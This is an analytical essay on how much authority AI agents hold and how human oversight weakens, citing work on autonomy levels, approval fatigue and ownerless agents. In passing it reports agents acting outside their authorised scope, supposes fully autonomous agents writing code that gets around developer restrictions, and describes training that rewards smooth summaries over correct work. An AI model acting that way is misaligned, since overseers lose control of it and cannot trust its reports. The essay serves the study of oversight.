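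A deeper problem with the phrase "failure of governance" is that it fits almost any accident, because somebody always built the machine or switched it on. Tracing the harm to that person helps settle who should answer for it, but doesn't show that any available form of governance would have prevented it. If an agent is too unpredictable to test and too fast to stop, the only governance that works may be to leave it switched off. Radanliev concedes that opacity and limited control make responsibility harder to assign.

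The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also stresses continuity with the past, but is more of a forecast. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building applications and from adopting them. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, during which people and organisations will keep most of the control and controlling AI will become a growing share of everyone's job. They set aside "superintelligent" AI, which they consider incoherent as usually described. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises their historical case as the view that bubbles, monopolies and lost jobs are normal effects of a new technology, as with the railways and AT&T.

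In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls part of the reasoning a non sequitur. She argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Thompson accepts the forecast about jobs but rejects the one about danger. He thinks AI is abnormal because it develops capabilities that even its developers don't expect, and that this could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release.

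Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They grant that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. But they think restrictions are brittle because openly available models are only months behind the best ones, and they would rather make society better at withstanding harm. Their example is software that searches for security flaws, which has outperformed any unaided person for years and which anyone could download, yet it became a standard part of defence.

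Slow adoption may also do little to limit the authority that agents are given. A company can take years to reorganise its work around a new tool, but one employee can give an agent access to a bank account in a minute. The history of share trading supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since people did tighten their control over the programs with capital limits and circuit breakers. But they did so mostly after the crashes, and it is less clear that tightening control after a failure would be enough for a system with wider powers.

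### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and her co-authors, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, think nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They define an AI agent as software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", which means it works out what to do in its particular situation, where the same action may not always have the same result. A fully autonomous agent, the last of five levels, can also write and run its own code beyond the constraints people set in advance. The table describes the levels in terms of functions, which are pieces of a program that each do one job, such as sending an email.

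| Level | What the AI model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How functions run | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
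| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues compared the levels by reviewing what companies, researchers and journalists had written about agents and considering 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that the risks to people grow as users hand over control. The move to the last level matters most for security. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can access, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. At the last level, the agent writes its own code and may find a way around such restrictions that the developers never thought of.

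One precedent is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case is good evidence for keeping people in a decision when they have an independent source of information. It is weaker evidence about autonomous agents, because the computers were faulty warning equipment that had no discretion and could not launch anything. Human checks have also failed in easier conditions, as when the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data and shot down an airliner.

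The paper concludes that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit, although its own analysis finds that assistance and efficiency can improve as agents gain autonomy. Its case must therefore be that full autonomy, the fifth level, adds little benefit beyond the fourth. Supporters argue that full autonomy could compensate for human error and irrationality, and some people who want to build AI with human-level general abilities think it could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

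Risk does not always rise with autonomy. The reactor trip and the F-16's collision-avoidance system make people safer by acting without approval. But each does one thing in one kind of emergency, and its designers could test most of what it would do. Both would also rank at or below the bottom of the five levels, since neither needs an AI model to choose its actions.

Like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the five levels don't measure whether anyone can take back the system's power. An agent may be "fully autonomous" in the paper's sense even if its owner can delete it at any moment. An immutable blockchain program might not reach even the first level.

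The boundary of the fifth level is also blurred. In the paper's table, a system reaches that level by creating and running new code, so a coding assistant that runs a ten-line script in a sealed test environment would qualify. The paper's definition would exclude that assistant because it stays within limits that people set. The paper's warning is more persuasive under the definition, where the danger comes from code that can get around those limits. Even then, the argument rests on plausible reasons rather than measured harm, so it supports caution about the fifth level better than it supports a complete ban.

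### How much authority agents have in 2026

Agents now have a good deal of discretion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that plan a task, choose their tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. That puts them at about the fourth of the five levels.

AI agents have much less independence from the people who use them. Developers design agents to ask for approval as they work, so a person is at least nominally involved in some of the steps. The user can presumably also stop the task or cut off the agent's access to an account. People have therefore let agents make many choices while keeping the power to revoke that authority.

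In 2026, developers disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported. Power that a machine takes, as a computer worm does, differs from granted power because nobody has chosen its scope and nobody can begin to withdraw it until they notice. The incidents still matter to anyone thinking of appointing an AI to an office or letting it run a company, because a narrow grant of power is safe only to the extent that the agent tends to stay within it.

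### Will supervision become pointless?

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Fagan (2026) expects much human supervision to disappear because people will stop needing it. He argues that companies employ managers because circumstances change in ways that nobody can write rules for. A manager who could buy materials only at a fixed price, for example, could not save money when prices fell. But a manager adds less where a machine can compute the best decision.

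Fagan's example is a company that sells automated tax advice. At first, its directors might ask human specialists to check how the software interpreted new tax rules. Once the software was better than the specialists, the directors could probably do their duty by making sure it was up to date. Nobody checks a pocket calculator by hand, and Fagan thinks that on this view the wider erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time".

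Comparing AI agents to calculators is generous to the agents. Anyone can check a calculator's answers, and a calculator that worked yesterday will work on tomorrow's numbers. Software that outperformed the specialists on last year's tax returns might fail under a new law, and directors who had dismissed the specialists would struggle to find out. Patriot's automatic mode had a similar weakness, since it was designed for heavy missile attacks and became dangerous when many friendly aircraft were flying. If a machine does better than people on average, that is a good reason to use it, but a weaker reason to stop checking whether it still does better.

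Fagan also notes that American law requires corporate directors to be human, and he cites a scholar who argues that boards handing decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it. Legislators could change such rules, though even Argentina's bill on automated companies keeps a human administrator. Fagan accepts that every corporation today relies on managerial discretion, because some changes are unforeseeable. His forecast is more plausible for separate, routine tasks, which companies could spin off, than for whole businesses.

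He imagines a program that compiles a newsletter from the web, emails it to subscribers and charges them for it. If the record of its owner disappeared, the program could keep publishing and collecting money without supervision. The economist Tyler Cowen raises a related case in which agents create further agents without anyone's instruction. Cowen suggests that nobody would own these new agents, and he worries that their untaxed labour would undercut people and taxed machines.

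Fagan would solve this with old property rules. If the software runs on a server that one person or firm uses exclusively, it should belong to them. If it runs on a large hosting company's machines, it should belong to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody of it, and the new owner should pay its taxes. If no one finds that worth doing, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

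The proposal is attractive because it creates someone who can be sued and has the authority to switch the agent off. But a well-secured agent might be very hard to take custody of, and the well-secured agents would tend to be the most harmful ones. The hosting company might still be able to turn off the machine, but it would first have to know which of its customers' programs had no owner.

### What a missing precedent can prove

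Even if no machine has ever held both absolute autonomy and broad executive power, someone might still be able to grant them. Parliaments have already given legal force to computers' decisions, and developers have destroyed the keys that let them control programs holding other people's money. A reckless enough government or company could try to give an AI agent both kinds of power.

The absence of a precedent would not show that granting an AI agent such power is unsafe, either. A hundred attempts that ended badly would be strong evidence of danger, but a lack of attempts tells us very little unless we know the reason for it. In 1978 no undersea robot worked entirely alone because engineers did not know how to build one, which has no bearing on whether such a robot would have been safe. The Soviet high command, however, seems to have had a plan for fully automatic nuclear retaliation and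 to have rejected it as too dangerous. That refusal is some evidence of danger, since its members understood the equipment and had strong reasons to want it.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a general machine will perform well because a narrow one has. A reactor's shutdown system monitors ten conditions, and engineers can test every one. An agent that chooses among 20 possible actions at each of 15 steps has 20^15 possible sequences, or about 3 × 10^19. A computer testing a million sequences per second would need around a million years to test them all. Engineers can sample the sequences and group similar ones, so the problem isn't hopeless. But they can't inspect every sequence, as they nearly can for the reactor.

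An agent with a wide scope can also go wrong in more ways. A broken thermostat can do only as much harm as the furnace it controls, while an agent that writes code or moves money may cause harm far from its assigned task. A long record of safe thermostats would therefore be weak evidence that such an agent is safe.

Discretion can also make a machine safer. In May 2010 a mutual fund's program kept selling futures as the market collapsed because its rule did not include price. An agent that better understood what its owner wanted might have slowed down. Narrow machines often fail because they apply a fixed rule in a situation its designers did not foresee, and a general system has at least some chance of noticing. The record of narrow machines could therefore overstate the danger of agents in this respect while understating it in others, and it is hard to say in advance which effect is larger.

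### How supervising a machine weakens the supervisor

The precedents apply best to autonomous AI agents where they concern the human supervisor, because human attention and memory have not changed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." The central one, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain it, is that an operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline as the automated system becomes more capable, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

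When a machine handles the ordinary work in a control room, the operator gets less practice. He also loses track of what the plant is doing, because watching a machine that rarely fails is dull and he learns less from it than he would from running the plant himself. When something happens that the machine can't handle, he has to take over while out of practice and work out what has been happening. A more reliable machine may therefore need a better-trained supervisor, although a company that has just bought such a machine will be tempted to spend less on training.

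The 2026 paper argues that AI agents make this worse, in part because the supervisor is usually also the user. This person wants the agent to finish the task but is also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. The agent produces plans, explanations and results faster than the user can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. If it asks 200 times a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking every request would take ten hours. Most people will start approving requests without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue.

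People then rely on shortcuts instead of judgement. The paper, which sums up its argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. Other studies found that people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

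They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including whether they approve of a result. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward an agent for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful checking even rarer. This could happen without the agent intending it, because approval is easier to measure than correct work.

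Decades of research support the general effect of automation on attention and skill. The findings about agents are newer, and many come from self-reports or related uses of AI. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system's help, but writing with help is different from supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during a task doesn't by itself show a loss of skill. The paper calls that evidence initial and the feedback loop potential. The evidence therefore doesn't yet fully support its slogan, though the mechanism is plausible.

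Critics say that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt to them. Other critics expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that these would help, but note that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that they can even make people trust a system too much.

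The proposed remedies include having users write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and grouping related requests into batches. Organisations could also limit how long anyone supervises at a stretch, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Someone who benefits from an agent's output should not approve it.

The most informative remedy may be to plant known errors and count how many the supervisor finds. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also finds 30 real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to spot, there were probably around 50 of them, and the reviewer missed 20. An organisation that does this learns how well its reviewers catch errors, which it can't learn just by requiring human approval. But monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data for other purposes. Early evidence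 also suggests that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

### When human review adds error

All of this assumes that good supervision is worth having, which some scholars dispute. According to Fagan, the law professor Orly Lobel thinks human oversight of certain decisions does more harm than good, and would have the law remove people from those decisions altogether.

Let *e* be the share of decisions that the machine gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, so review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

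A reviewer who corrects 60% of a machine's errors and spoils 2% of its correct decisions would cut a 10% error rate to 5.8%. If a better machine were wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer would raise the error rate to about 2.4%, because there would be fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. Automation bias would lower the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and boredom probably would too, so as machines improve, review could start adding more errors than it removes even sooner.

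The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and often they aren't. A reviewer who spoils 20 harmless decisions but prevents one ruinous payment may be worth having. It therefore makes sense to reserve human review for decisions that are hard to reverse. Australia's immigration department does something like this when it lets computers help grant visas but requires an officer to refuse one. It also makes sense to let reviewers block harmful acts but not start them, because that gives them fewer ways to add error.

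Lobel's position, as Fagan reports it, concerns people's role in individual decisions. It doesn't justify giving up the power to withdraw a machine's authority. People need that power even over a better machine, because its owner may change its purpose or its surroundings may change. A company could reasonably stop checking each of an agent's routine purchases if it kept a spending limit and the ability to cut off the agent's access. But it would have to practise cutting off access, and keep some employees who still know how to do the purchasing themselves.
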